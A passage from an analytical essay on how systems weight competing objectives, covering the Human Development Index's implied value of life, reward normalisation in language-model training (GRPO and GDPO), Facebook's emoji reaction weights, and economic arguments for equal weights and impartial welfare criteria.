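In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated the value that the index implicitly places on a year of life expectancy in each country. In Zimbabwe, whose income was barely above the bottom of the scale, a year was worth $0.51 per person per year. In the richest countries it was worth about $9,000. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's annual income by 52 cents a head and shortened average life by a year would therefore have raised the country's score. The highest valuation was over 17,000 times the lowest, while the highest income was only 460 times the lowest. Changing to the new formula had lowered the value of longevity in all but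 eight of 169 countries. It is very unlikely that anyone at the programme wanted this, and Ravallion suspects that the designers had not adequately considered which trade-offs were acceptable.

Francisco Rodríguez, who defended the index, replied that such trade-offs were irrelevant to it and that it was even incorrect to calculate them. Ravallion (2010) answered in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* that Rodríguez had himself faulted the old index for its constant trade-offs. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that the alternative Ravallion favoured has more sensible trade-offs, while the official index produces more sensible rankings. A strange trade-off may do little harm in a ranking if no country is near the point where it matters, but it would do more harm in a system that used the same formula to choose between a clinic and a road.

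The choice of weights matters more for some rankings than for others. Blancard and Hoarau (2011), in *Optimizing the new formulation of the United Nations' human development index*, let an optimisation method choose the weights and got a ranking of 169 economies close to the official one, which they took as some support for equal weights. By contrast, Decancq and Lugo describe a study of 329 American metropolitan areas in which 59 could come either first or last, depending on the weights. Part of the difference is probably that the components of the Human Development Index are strongly correlated, at about 0.8 in one early analysis, so most weights will produce a similar order. Equal weights therefore do little harm in that index, even if they aren't the correct ones.

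### Training language models on several rewards

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train a model to be, for example, both accurate and brief. In a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question and a program gives each answer a reward. The method subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's *advantage*, which determines how strongly training encourages similar answers. When there are several rewards, developers have usually added them up and then normalised the total in this way. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on training a model to turn music into computer programs, notes that rewards with a high variance can then override the weights the developer intended.

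Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose normalising each reward separately and then adding the results. Suppose there are two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, and one answer fails on both. If the other answer succeeds on one reward, GRPO gives the pair advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If it succeeds on both, GRPO gives the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. Separate normalisation gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case, so an answer that succeeds on both rewards gets twice the advantage of one that succeeds on only one.

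They tested the methods by training a small model to use software tools. One reward was 1 for a correctly formatted answer and 0 otherwise. The other ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the model chose the tool and its settings, so at equal weights it could change the total by up to six times as much. The results are averages over five runs.

| Method | Correct format | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
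| Before training | 4.74% | 17.88% |
| Add rewards, subtract the average only | 0% | 29.26% |
| Add rewards, then normalise fully (GRPO) | 76.33% | 30.18% |
| Normalise each reward, then add (GDPO) | 80.66% | 32.81% |

All three training methods gave the rewards equal weight, yet one produced a model that never got the format right. The larger range of the accuracy reward can't be the whole explanation, since GRPO adds up the same raw rewards and got the format right 76% of the time. GRPO may have done better because it divides by the standard deviation, which is small when all the answers in a group are equally inaccurate, so any difference in format is magnified. GDPO's advantage over GRPO was modest, and on a larger model it shrank to 82.23% against 81.64% for format.

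A second experiment shows that objectives can have unequal influence even when their rewards have equal ranges. Liu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another of 1 for staying under 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Brevity is much easier to learn than mathematics. In the training run they describe in most detail, the model reached nearly full marks for length within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dipped. When they trained a larger model using GDPO with equal weights, the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, fell from 85.6% to 0.2%, but accuracy also fell, from 55.4% before training to 53.1%. Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, and the share of overlong answers rose clearly only at 0.25.

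The developers wanted accuracy first and brevity second. Changing the reward to reflect that order, so that an answer earned the point for brevity only if it was also correct, worked better than any weight they tried. Accuracy rose to 57.7%, with 12.3% of answers over the length limit, and changes in the weights had more predictable effects.

Rewards can still have unequal influence after each is normalised separately. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) shows that under idealised conditions a reward's contribution to training is proportional to the share of answer groups in which it varies. A safety reward that varies in 10% of groups would contribute an eighth as much as a style reward that varies in 80%. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that positively correlated rewards raise each other's influence on the total, the same effect Paruolo and colleagues found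 in university rankings.

### Facebook's five points for every emotion

An older case is the formula that ranks posts in Facebook users' news feeds. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article, reconstructs its history from internal documents. From 2017 the formula gave every emoji reaction ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry") the same weight, five times that of a like. The company reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than a like and showed a stronger response. Staff warned early on that this might favour controversial posts, and in 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

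An objective can have a small effective weight across a whole system and a large one in the cases that cause the most trouble. The magazine Reason (2021) objected to the emphasis on anger. Users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, so with both reactions worth five points, "love" contributed about 25 times as much to the scores overall. That is a fair point about the average feed, but angry reactions clustered on particular posts, where they could make up a large part of the score.

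The formula also set no upper limit on a post's score. An average post scored a few hundred, but some scored as much as a billion. Facebook could halve the score of a post it judged harmful, which pushed most such posts far down the feed but left a post with a billion points at the top.

Some employees proposed giving the reactions different values. One such plan depended on managers being "comfortable with the principle of different values for different reaction types", and the company dropped it at the last minute. A staff member later wrote that the company had chosen caution by not trying to distinguish between emotions. Keeping the values equal amounted to deciding that anger was as good a sign of what users wanted as love, even though it looked like the neutral choice.

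Facebook cut the weight of each emoji reaction to four likes in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it cut the weight of "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before.

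## What are the arguments for equal weights, and do they hold?

### The argument from ignorance

Facebook's reluctance to distinguish between emotions resembles an old rule about probability. According to the *principle of insufficient reason*, which Sinn (1980) traces to Bernoulli in 1713 and Laplace in 1814, anyone who has no reason to think one event more likely than another should treat them as equally probable. Someone about to throw an ordinary die therefore gives each face a probability of one in six. The same idea yields a short argument for equal weights:

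1. The designers of a system have no reason to think that any of its objectives matters more than another.
2. Without a reason to treat things differently, one should treat them alike.
3. The designers should therefore give every objective the same weight.

The first premise is true of designers who have compared the objectives and found the reasons evenly balanced, but it is also true of designers who have never compared them. A hospital that has not asked how much money an extra year of life is worth has no reason to favour survival over cost, but it could find one by asking.

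Even when the premise is true, the conclusion depends on how the designers divide up their aims. A die has six faces whoever throws it, whereas the four events in the Allegheny housing tool could make up four objectives, three or two. Equal weights on each list give different results:

| List of objectives | Homelessness | Jail | Mental health stay | Emergency visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate events | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
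| Housing, justice, health | 33% | 33% | 17% | 17% |
| Homelessness, everything else | 50% | 17% | 17% | 17% |

The last row shows the weights the county uses, though it may have chosen them for quite different reasons. They look unequal only if one counts four objectives. The software documentation for pymcdm lists equal weights under the heading *Objective weights* and sets each weight at 1/n for n criteria. One can apply this formula without an opinion about the criteria, but someone still has to decide how many criteria there are.

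Designers do not always choose how to divide the objectives. If each objective is one person's welfare, there are as many objectives as people, so Harsanyi's observer can give everyone a weight of 1/n. Anyone can check whether a die's faces are equally likely by throwing it repeatedly and counting the results. Sinn, who defends the principle of insufficient reason, concedes that such a check is usually impossible in economic decisions, and it is hard to imagine what the equivalent check would be for weights.

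The layout of the list also seems to influence people who set weights by judgment. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, studied how people's weights change when an objective is split into more detailed ones. Experiments of this kind suggest that splitting an objective raises its weight. One explanation, modelled in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, is that people start from equal shares and adjust too little. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* reports the same habit in judgments of probability, even among leading experts in decision analysis, although knowledge of the subject reduced it. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that averages over large groups do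 not describe individuals and tend towards even weights anyway, so it is unclear how strongly the effect applies to any one designer. Still, a designer who finds equal weights natural should ask whether they would seem as natural with a different list.

A more careful version of the argument treats the right weights as unknown. Suppose there are three objectives, and the designers regard every set of positive weights that adds up to 1 as equally likely. The average weight for each objective is then one-third, so ranking options by their expected value is the same as ranking them with equal weights. This still takes the list of objectives and the rating scales for granted, and the result depends heavily on the designers knowing nothing about the weights. If they know only the order of importance, and discard every set of weights that contradicts it, the averages become 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11,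 from most to least important.

Not knowing the right weights supports equal weights only when the ignorance is nearly complete. In the housing example, the benefits to the three groups were (10, 10, 1) under option A, (7, 6, 4) under B and (5, 5, 5) under C. If the department knows that a unit of benefit matters most in group 3, then in group 1, then in group 2, but not by how much, B scores 5.06, C 5.00 and A 4.50. Option A, which won with equal weights, now comes last.

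### The statistical argument

Psychologists defend equal weights differently, by arguing that they work. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares two ways of predicting an outcome from a weighted sum. A "proper" model uses the weights that best fit past cases, while an "improper" one gets its weights some other way, such as by intuition or by setting them all equal. The argument is that if improper models predict about as well, fitting the weights is not worth the trouble, and designers may as well use equal ones.

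One of Dawes's examples concerns graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon. The predictors were each student's admission test score, earlier grades and the selectivity of their previous college, and the target was the rating the faculty gave the student some years later. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the outcomes in this and three other cases (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation).

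| Target | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Fitted weights, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (two groups of judges) | 0.33 and 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Oregon students' faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given | 0.97 |

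Equal weights beat the human judges every time. They also beat fitted weights on new cases in both student examples, because weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance patterns in it. Dawes reports that fitted weights may need as many as 15 or 20 cases per predictor before they do better than equal ones. The Illinois study had 90 students and ten predictors, or nine students per predictor. The psychiatric study had 861 patients and eleven predictors, or about 78 patients per predictor, and its fitted weights clearly predicted better than equal ones.

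Dawes attaches conditions to the result. The statistician must first standardise the predictors so that they all have the same average and spread. Dawes says that adding raw test scores to raw grades would be "nonsensical". Someone must also know whether each predictor rises or falls with better outcomes, so that it can be scored with higher values suggesting better ones. The predictors should not be negatively correlated with each other.

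This last condition causes the most trouble for a system with competing objectives. Take two standardised objectives, X and Y, with a correlation of r. One designer ranks options by 2X + Y and another by X + 2Y. The correlation between their totals is

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r).

If r is 0.5, the correlation between the totals is 0.93, and the designers will mostly agree. If r is 0, it is 0.80, the figure that Dawes gives. But if r is −0.8, as it might be for survival and low cost when the best treatments are expensive, it is zero, so knowing one designer's total doesn't help predict the other's. Conflict is also more common among the options that a system seriously considers than among all options, because once it has discarded the dominated ones, any option that beats another on X must do worse on Y.

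Weights used for prediction can also be tested against the outcome they are meant to predict. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells an example in which Dawes predicted whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. The result was positive for 28 of 30 happy couples and negative for all 12 unhappy ones. The researchers could test the formula because the couples told them whether they were happy. Nobody can test a trade-off between survival and cost that way, because no later event reveals the right balance.

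Dawes offers a partial reply, using the example of an admissions committee that may care about a student's eventual professional success, which nobody can measure for decades. Dawes suggests adding up the standardised scores, since the committee knows that ability and past achievement point towards success. That seems reasonable, but it works because the scores are all evidence of the same thing. Allegheny County could make a similar argument for its housing tool, since it treats the four events as indicators of harm. It could check its records to see whether the risks rise and fall together. The argument doesn't apply to a hospital that wants both survival and low cost, because the hospital isn't using them as evidence of something else.

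Dawes also describes a case in which equal weights settled a political dispute. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they expected to stop an attacker more reliably. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that hollow-point bullets caused far worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on stopping power, risk of serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers proposed equal ones. The bullet that scored highest had more stopping power than the old one and was less likely to injure, and all parties accepted it.

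The equal weights probably explain only part of the success. The new bullet was better than the old one on every count, so it would have scored higher under any positive weights. Dawes mentions that eight bullets were undominated, and the weights mattered only for the choice among those eight. The experts' ratings for injury and for danger to bystanders were also almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights on three objectives gave about two-thirds of the total weight to avoiding harm and one-third to stopping power. Separating the question of what a bullet should do from what each bullet does may have mattered more than weighting the objectives equally.

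### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Economists have tried to derive the weights from more basic principles. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, did not rely on the imaginary observer of his other argument. He proved a theorem about *lotteries*, which are options with uncertain outcomes. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, give a version with three main premises:

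1. Each person's preferences among lotteries follow the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, so a utility function vᵢ represents them by its expected value.
2. Society's ranking of lotteries follows the same theory.
3. If everyone finds lottery p at least as good as q, society does too, and if someone also strictly prefers p, so does society.

Given enough variety in people's preferences, society must rank lotteries by

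W(p) = w₁v₁(p) + w₂v₂(p) + … + wₙvₙ(p) + c,

where every weight is positive and c is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

The proof starts from the third premise, which implies that if each person's expected utility is the same under two lotteries, the lotteries are equally good for society. Social value therefore depends only on the list of utilities. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, then by the first premise each person's utility for the toss is the average of their utilities for the two lotteries. By the second, the social value of the toss is the average of the two social values. With a biased coin, both averages are weighted by the coin's probabilities. The only functions of the utilities that meet this condition for every bias are weighted sums plus a constant.

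The theorem does not fix the weights. Its utilities are like temperatures, in that the zero and the size of the unit are a matter of choice. As with the benefits in the housing example, calling the weights equal means nothing until someone has chosen the units. Even then, the premises allow a weight of 1 for Ann and 99 for Bob. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, point out that the weights may also depend on what people want. A planner could almost ignore people with "bad taste", or give extra weight to a minority with unusual preferences, and still satisfy every premise.

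This limits the theorem's use in designing AI systems. A forum post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies it to a hypothetical AI that must combine everyone's preferences (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should pursue what people would want if they were better informed). The post recommends agreeing on a way to normalise each person's utilities and then adding them up. The theorem supports adding the utilities but doesn't help with choosing the normalisation, which determines how much each person counts.

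The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, that the sum may not be a sum of well-being. Suppose Ann's well-being could be 0, 25 or 100 on some scale, and she is cautious enough to be indifferent between a certain 25 and an even chance of 0 or 100. Her utilities in the theorem's sense are then 0, 0.5 and 1. If Bob is just like her, total utility is 1 whether one of them gets 100 and the other gets 0, or both get 25. The equally weighted sum therefore ranks the two outcomes equally, although total well-being is 100 in the first and 50 in the second.

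In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves replies on Harsanyi's behalf that "well-being" had no such exact meaning before decision theory. People could say that one life was better than another, but there was no fact about whether the middle life scored 25 or 50, so Harsanyi was free to define the word precisely through choices among lotteries. This is a good answer if no independent scale exists. But Greaves deliberately leaves aside how to compare one person's utility with another's, and the weights depend on that comparison.

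The second premise is also open to dispute. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) discusses an example from the economist Peter Diamond, in which only one of two identical twins can have a benefit. Giving it to the first twin for certain produces a total of 1, and tossing a coin for it produces 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Many people think the coin is fairer, but a weighted sum with equal weights gives both options the same score. Harsanyi answers that the same theory of choice should govern private and moral decisions, but someone who thinks a fair chance has value in itself will not accept that.

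An obvious way to get equal weights is to add anonymity, or symmetry among people, as a condition. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that the weights are equal in a version of the theorem that assumes anonymity and lets only utilities affect the ranking. But the person making the judgment must still choose comparable units beforehand, and D'Aspremont and Gevers note that Harsanyi's model offers "no clue" how to do so.

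### Deriving equal weights from impartiality

*Relative utilitarianism* fixes the units by rule. It gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1, then adds:

R(p) = Σ (vᵢ(p) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ).

This is 0-to-1 scaling, so the result still depends on which options are on the list. Several economists have nevertheless argued that impartiality leads to this scaling.

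Edi Karni published one such argument in 1998. As Karni and Weymark explain it, he assumes that all people with a 70% chance of their best outcome and a 30% chance of their worst are equally well off, and likewise for every other probability. Impartiality then requires society to be indifferent between giving Ann a 70% chance and Bob a 20% chance, and the reverse. In a weighted sum, this is possible only if each person's weight is one divided by the range of their utilities. This scaling comes from assuming that everyone's best outcome is equally good for them and everyone's worst equally bad.

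Karni and Weymark keep Harsanyi's premises and add a condition for cases in which only two people disagree. If Ann prefers p to q exactly as strongly as Bob prefers q to p, society must be indifferent. They measure the strength of a preference by the difference in utility on the 0-to-1 scale. If the difference is d for both people, indifference means that w₁d − w₂d = 0, so the two weights are equal. The derivation is valid, but its conclusion depends on the chosen measure of strength. They call this choice a normative judgment that treats people as having the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not".

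In *Relative utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) start instead from the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no rule for combining individual rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. They weaken it so that the strength of people's preferences can matter too, and show that relative utilitarianism, including its scaling, is then the only rule that satisfies the list.

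Börgers and Choo simplify the argument, which makes it easier to see where the scaling comes from. They ask how much of one person's chance of their best outcome a planner would give up to increase another person's chance of theirs, with the chance of the worst outcome making up the difference each time. They add three conditions to Harsanyi's:

- *Separability*: the rate of exchange between two people depends only on the preferences of those two, which rules out extra weight for being in a minority.
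- *Invariance*: the rate stays the same if the only change concerns options that everyone regards as equivalent to some lottery over the others.
- *Anonymity*: the planner treats everyone symmetrically.

The result depends mostly on invariance. Invariance rules out dividing by the standard deviation, for example, because moving a middling option changes the standard deviation of a person's utilities but not their range. It also rules out giving someone less weight for having bad taste. With anonymity, every rate of exchange must be one to one. Börgers and Choo present these as conditions that a planner's choices may or may not satisfy, and explicitly do not argue that a planner should satisfy them.

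*Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad* (Segal, 2000) uses the condition that always giving everything to Ann would be exactly as bad as always giving everything to Bob. Suppose that having nothing gives a person a utility of 0, and that Ann could get at most 10 from everything society has, while Bob could get at most 4. If their weights are w₁ and w₂, Ann's dictatorship is worth 10w₁ and Bob's is worth 4w₂. These are equal only if the weights are in the ratio of 1/10 to 1/4, so each person's weight can be set to the inverse of their maximum utility. This again puts everyone on a scale from 0 to 1.

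Someone who believes that utilities are comparable has a reason to reject Segal's condition, even though it sounds fair. If Ann would enjoy everything two and a half times as much as Bob, her dictatorship would waste less utility than his. All these arguments have a similar problem when the stakes are unequal. Suppose a bus timetable determines whether Ann gets home a minute earlier and whether Bob reaches his dialysis appointment. On a scale that runs from each person's worst timetable to their best, the two concerns count the same. A defender could reply that the scale should cover everything that might happen in a person's life, so that Ann's minute becomes a tiny fraction of it. That would help, but a bus company does not have the information to build that scale.

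The arguments are weaker still for objectives that are not people. Segal's condition would make a hospital that considered only cost exactly as bad as one that considered only survival. The first would let patients die to save small sums, and the second would spend any amount to extend a life by a day. Impartiality gives no reason to judge them equally bad, since neither cost nor survival has a claim to equal treatment, though some people may still judge them so.

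### The practical argument

A designer can accept all these objections and still prefer equal weights for practical reasons. Equal weights are easy to explain and leave little room for manipulation, and people who disagree about everything else may accept them, as the parties in Denver did. *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* (Danielson, 2023), a survey of methods for decisions with several criteria, reports that decision-makers often struggle to state exact trade-offs, particularly when there are many criteria.

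Exact trade-offs are hard to state, which is a good reason not to demand them, but equal weights are not the only alternative. People who can't say how much more survival matters than cost may still agree that survival matters more, and ranking the objectives by importance is enough to produce weights such as 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11.

Scaling scores from 0 to 1 only partly prevents manipulation. If people report their own scores, scaling stops anyone from gaining influence by multiplying all their numbers by ten, but they can still misreport their scores for options between their best and worst. Suppose Ann's true scores for three options are 1, 0.8 and 0, and Bob's are 0.4, 1 and 0. The second option wins by 1.8 to 1.4. If Ann reports 0 for the second option, its total falls to 1 and her favourite wins.

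More seriously, whoever draws up the list of objectives can control the result by leaving a concern out or by listing it more than once, as in the hospital that counted survival twice. An official could make safety count three times as much as cost by listing it separately for passengers, pedestrians and cyclists.

Defenders can fairly reply that this power exists under any system. An objective left off the list gets no weight under unequal weighting either, and if the experiments on splitting are right, people who set weights by judgment tend to give more weight to whatever the list describes in most detail. But when weights are negotiable, someone who notices the three entries for safety can ask for a lower weight on each. Under a rule of equal weights, they can only challenge the list.

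A public body could let the affected groups approve the list of objectives, and could finalize it before anyone knows which options are available. Both steps would make abuse harder, but they would also bring back much of the disagreement that equal weights were supposed to avoid, because each group would have a reason to ask for more entries for its own concern.

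## Does impartiality decide between the total, the product and the worst off?

Suppose a housing department counts its three groups of applicants equally, and everyone accepts the scale it uses to measure their benefits. It still has to choose among option A, with benefits of (10, 10, 1), option B, with (7, 6, 4), and option C, with (5, 5, 5). Impartiality requires only that swapping the groups' benefits leave an option's value unchanged. Many formulas meet that requirement, and any of the three options can come first, depending on the formula.

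### Symmetric formulas and their winners

The three simplest are the *sum criterion*, W(u) = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, the *product criterion*, W(u) = u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ, and the *minimum criterion*, W(u) = min(u₁, …, uₙ). A has the largest sum, B the largest product and C the largest minimum.

The *power mean* connects them:

Mₚ(u) = [(u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p).

At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, which ranks options in the same order as the sum. As p approaches 0 it approaches the nth root of the product, and as p falls without limit it approaches the lowest score. Chen and Hooker call this family *alpha fairness*, where α = 1 − p, and say it is unclear how to interpret α in practice. One possible interpretation is that if one person has half as much as another, the formula gives a small gain to the poorer person 2^(1 − p) times as much weight as an equal gain to the richer person.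 In the housing example, A wins if that factor is below about 1.6, B wins if it is between about 1.6 and 22, and C wins if it is above about 22.

The minimum criterion depends only on the lowest score, so it ranks (5, 5, 5) and (5, 5, 9) equally. *Leximin* fixes this by comparing the lowest scores, then the next lowest if those are equal, and so on. However, leximin is very sensitive to small errors. It ranks (5, 9, 9) above (5, 6, 6), but if the 5 in the first list should have been 4.99, the order reverses.

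The *generalised Gini criterion* sorts the scores from lowest to highest, u₍₁₎ ≤ u₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ u₍ₙ₎, and then adds them with weights that never increase:

W(u) = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎, with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0 and w₁ > 0.

Equal weights give the sum, and a weight of 1 on the lowest score gives the minimum.

| Criterion | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 21 | 17 | 15 | A |
| Product | 100 | 168 | 125 | B |
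| Minimum | 1 | 4 | 5 | C |
| Power mean, p = 0.5 | 5.96 | 5.59 | 5.00 | A |
| Power mean, p = −1 | 2.50 | 5.36 | 5.00 | B |
| Power mean, p = −4 | 1.32 | 4.93 | 5.00 | C |
| Generalised Gini, weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 5.50 | 5.20 | 5.00 | A |
| Generalised Gini, weights 0.56, 0.30, 0.14 | 4.96 | 5.02 | 5.00 | B |
| Generalised Gini, weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 3.70 | 4.70 | 5.00 | C |

If the Gini weights add up to 1, B can win only when the largest weight is between about 0.54 and 0.60. A department that has settled on the generalised Gini criterion therefore still has most of the decision left to make, because the result depends on the weights.

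The rating scale can also determine which criterion is applied. Adding the logarithms of the benefits ranks options in the same order as multiplying the benefits. A designer who records benefits as logarithms and then adds them is therefore using the product criterion, perhaps without knowing it. D'Aspremont and Gevers note more generally that a utilitarian's attitude to inequality lies in the shape of the individual scores, and that thoroughly rational observers can disagree completely about that shape.

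### The transfer principle and separability

The transfer principle, which requires a lossless transfer from a better-off to a worse-off position to count as an improvement, excludes the plain sum but allows most of the other criteria. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) note that every power mean with p below 1 satisfies it, as does any generalised Gini criterion with strictly decreasing weights. In the table, A, B and C each win under criteria of this kind. The principle can't rank the three options because transfers keep the total the same, and these options have totals of 21, 17 and 15. It therefore doesn't settle the department's question, which is how much total benefit to give up for a more even distribution.

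Peter Hammond proposed a stronger condition that does answer this. *Hammond equity* says that if a better-off person loses and a worse-off person gains, without reversing their order, the result is at least as good, however large the loss and however small the gain. The department could then go from A to C in two steps. Group 1 drops from 10 to 5 while group 3 rises from 1 to 3, and then group 2 drops from 10 to 5 while group 3 rises from 3 to 5. Each step gives a result at least as good as the one before, so C is at least as good as A, and similar steps show that C is at least as good as B. But the condition also permits taking nine units from a better-off group to give a thousandth of a unit to a worse-off one. Someone who doubts that the worst off should have absolute priority will doubt Hammond equity for the same reason.

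*Separability* requires that a decision not depend on people it does not affect. Suppose the department can give two groups either (4, 9) or (5, 6), and a third group gets the same benefit either way. Under the Gini weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the choice depends on the size of the third group's benefit. If that benefit is 1, the first option wins by 2.4 to 2.3. If it is 10, the second wins by 5.7 to 5.6. In both cases, (4, 9) wins under the product criterion and (5, 6) wins under leximin.

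Separability is practical because a department that accepts it needs no data on people the decision does not affect. The objection is that fairness may depend on how people stand relative to everyone else, including those who are unaffected. Separability does not single out a criterion, because the sum, the product, leximin and the other power means all satisfy it.

### What the numbers allow one to compare

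Amartya Sen, and later the economist Kevin Roberts, approached the choice through measurement. They first decide which comparisons between people the numbers support, then require the ranking of options to stay the same under any change of scale that preserves those comparisons. d'Aspremont and Gevers set out the results, which are clear-cut.

Suppose the scores measure gains and losses in a common unit, but each group's zero is arbitrary, so nobody can tell which group is better off. Adding a constant to one group's score under every option then changes nothing real. The sum is the only criterion that satisfies efficiency and symmetry and whose ranking of the options is unaffected by such additions. The proof uses an argument by the mathematician John Milnor, which applies to the housing example.

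1. Compare A with an imaginary option that gives every group 7. Symmetry allows one to sort both lists, which gives (1, 10, 10) and (7, 7, 7).
2. Since the zeros are arbitrary, one may subtract the smaller number in each position from both lists. This leaves (0, 3, 3) and (6, 0, 0).
3. Sorting gives (0, 3, 3) and (0, 0, 6), and subtracting again gives (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3).
4. These are the same list in a different order, so A is exactly as good as (7, 7, 7). By efficiency, (7, 7, 7) is better than B and C, so A is too.

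Now suppose that zero means the same thing for everyone but each group has its own unit. Multiplying one group's scores by a constant then changes only the unit. If all the scores are positive, applying the same argument to their logarithms leads to the product.

A third possibility is that the numbers show only who is better off than whom, like the grades "poor", "fair" and "good". Sums then mean little, because stretching the scale unevenly preserves the order but can change which sum is largest. In this case, for three or more people, leximin is the only criterion that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, separability and a mild condition that rules out always favoring the better off.

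If no comparisons between people are possible, impartiality is of no use. When the zeros and units of two people's scores are arbitrary, rescaling each person's scores separately doesn't affect which outcomes are equally good. By symmetry, (0, 1) is as good as (1, 0). If the first person's scores are rescaled from x to 5x and the second's from y to 0.9 + 0.1y, then (0, 1) is as good as (5, 0.9). If they are rescaled to 6x and 0.95 + 0.05y instead, (0, 1) is as good as (6, 0.95). So (5, 0.9) and (6, 0.95) are equally good, although the second is better for both people. Anyone who wants to be both impartial and efficient therefore has to make some comparison between people.

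These results force a choice only when information is lacking, so better measurement leaves more to moral judgment. The sum follows if one can't tell who is worse off, and leximin follows if one can tell who is worse off but not by how much. When scores support both kinds of comparison, as years of life arguably do, the sum, leximin and every generalised Gini criterion remain available. If the scores also share a meaningful zero, so do the product and the other power means.

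The results still help to check whether a criterion suits the data. The next table shows the winner when a clerk changes the scale for group 3 alone.

| Criterion | Original scores | Group 3's scores multiplied by 10 | 2 added to each of group 3's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A | C | A |
| Product | B | B | A |
| Minimum | C | A | B |
| Generalised Gini, weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | C | A | B |

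If group 3's scores are multiplied by ten, the options become (10, 10, 10), (7, 6, 40) and (5, 5, 50). Their products are 1,000, 1,680 and 1,250, so B still has the highest product, but A now has the highest minimum, 10. Fan and colleagues count the product's stability under rescaling as a practical advantage, because designers don't have to tune the relative scales of their objectives.

If a unit of benefit really does matter ten times as much to group 3, however, the product criterion cannot reflect that. Chen and Hooker therefore call its assumption of noncomparability strong. The product also depends on what level of benefit counts as zero. The mathematician John Nash, who introduced the criterion as a solution to bargaining problems, measured each person's gain from what they would have if no agreement were reached. That is a natural baseline for two firms negotiating a contract, but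 in a housing department it would mean that applicants get no extra weight for having worse alternatives, since only their gains enter the formula.

### Rawls and Harsanyi on risk

Rawls and Harsanyi both ask what people would choose without knowing who they will be, but they reach different criteria, largely because they disagree about risk. With an equal chance of belonging to each group, Harsanyi's observer expects a benefit of 7 under A, 5.67 under B and 5 under C, so it chooses A, provided that the benefits are utilities in Harsanyi's sense. Rawls denies that the parties in the original position have grounds for assigning any probabilities, even equal ones. They also choose only once, for their whole lives, and cannot go back on the agreement. Rawls concludes that they would compare the options by their worst positions, which favours C.

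Harsanyi attacked this reasoning in 1975. He imagined someone with a tedious, badly paid job in New York who is offered a far better one in Chicago but would have to fly there to take it. Someone who judges options by their worst possible outcomes should turn the job down because the plane might crash, and should never cross a street either. The criterion is just as extreme when the losses fall on other people, since it ranks (5, 5, 5) above (4.99, 1000, 1000).

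Rawls replied convincingly that he never meant the principle for such decisions. He meant it for the basic institutions of a society, where a bad result could be intolerable and where people can secure a decent minimum by choosing cautiously. In 1974 he wrote that it was not meant for small-scale questions such as how a doctor should treat patients. This answers the example of the flight to Chicago, but it also means that a designer can't simply cite Rawls to support a minimum criterion for ranking patients or housing applicants.

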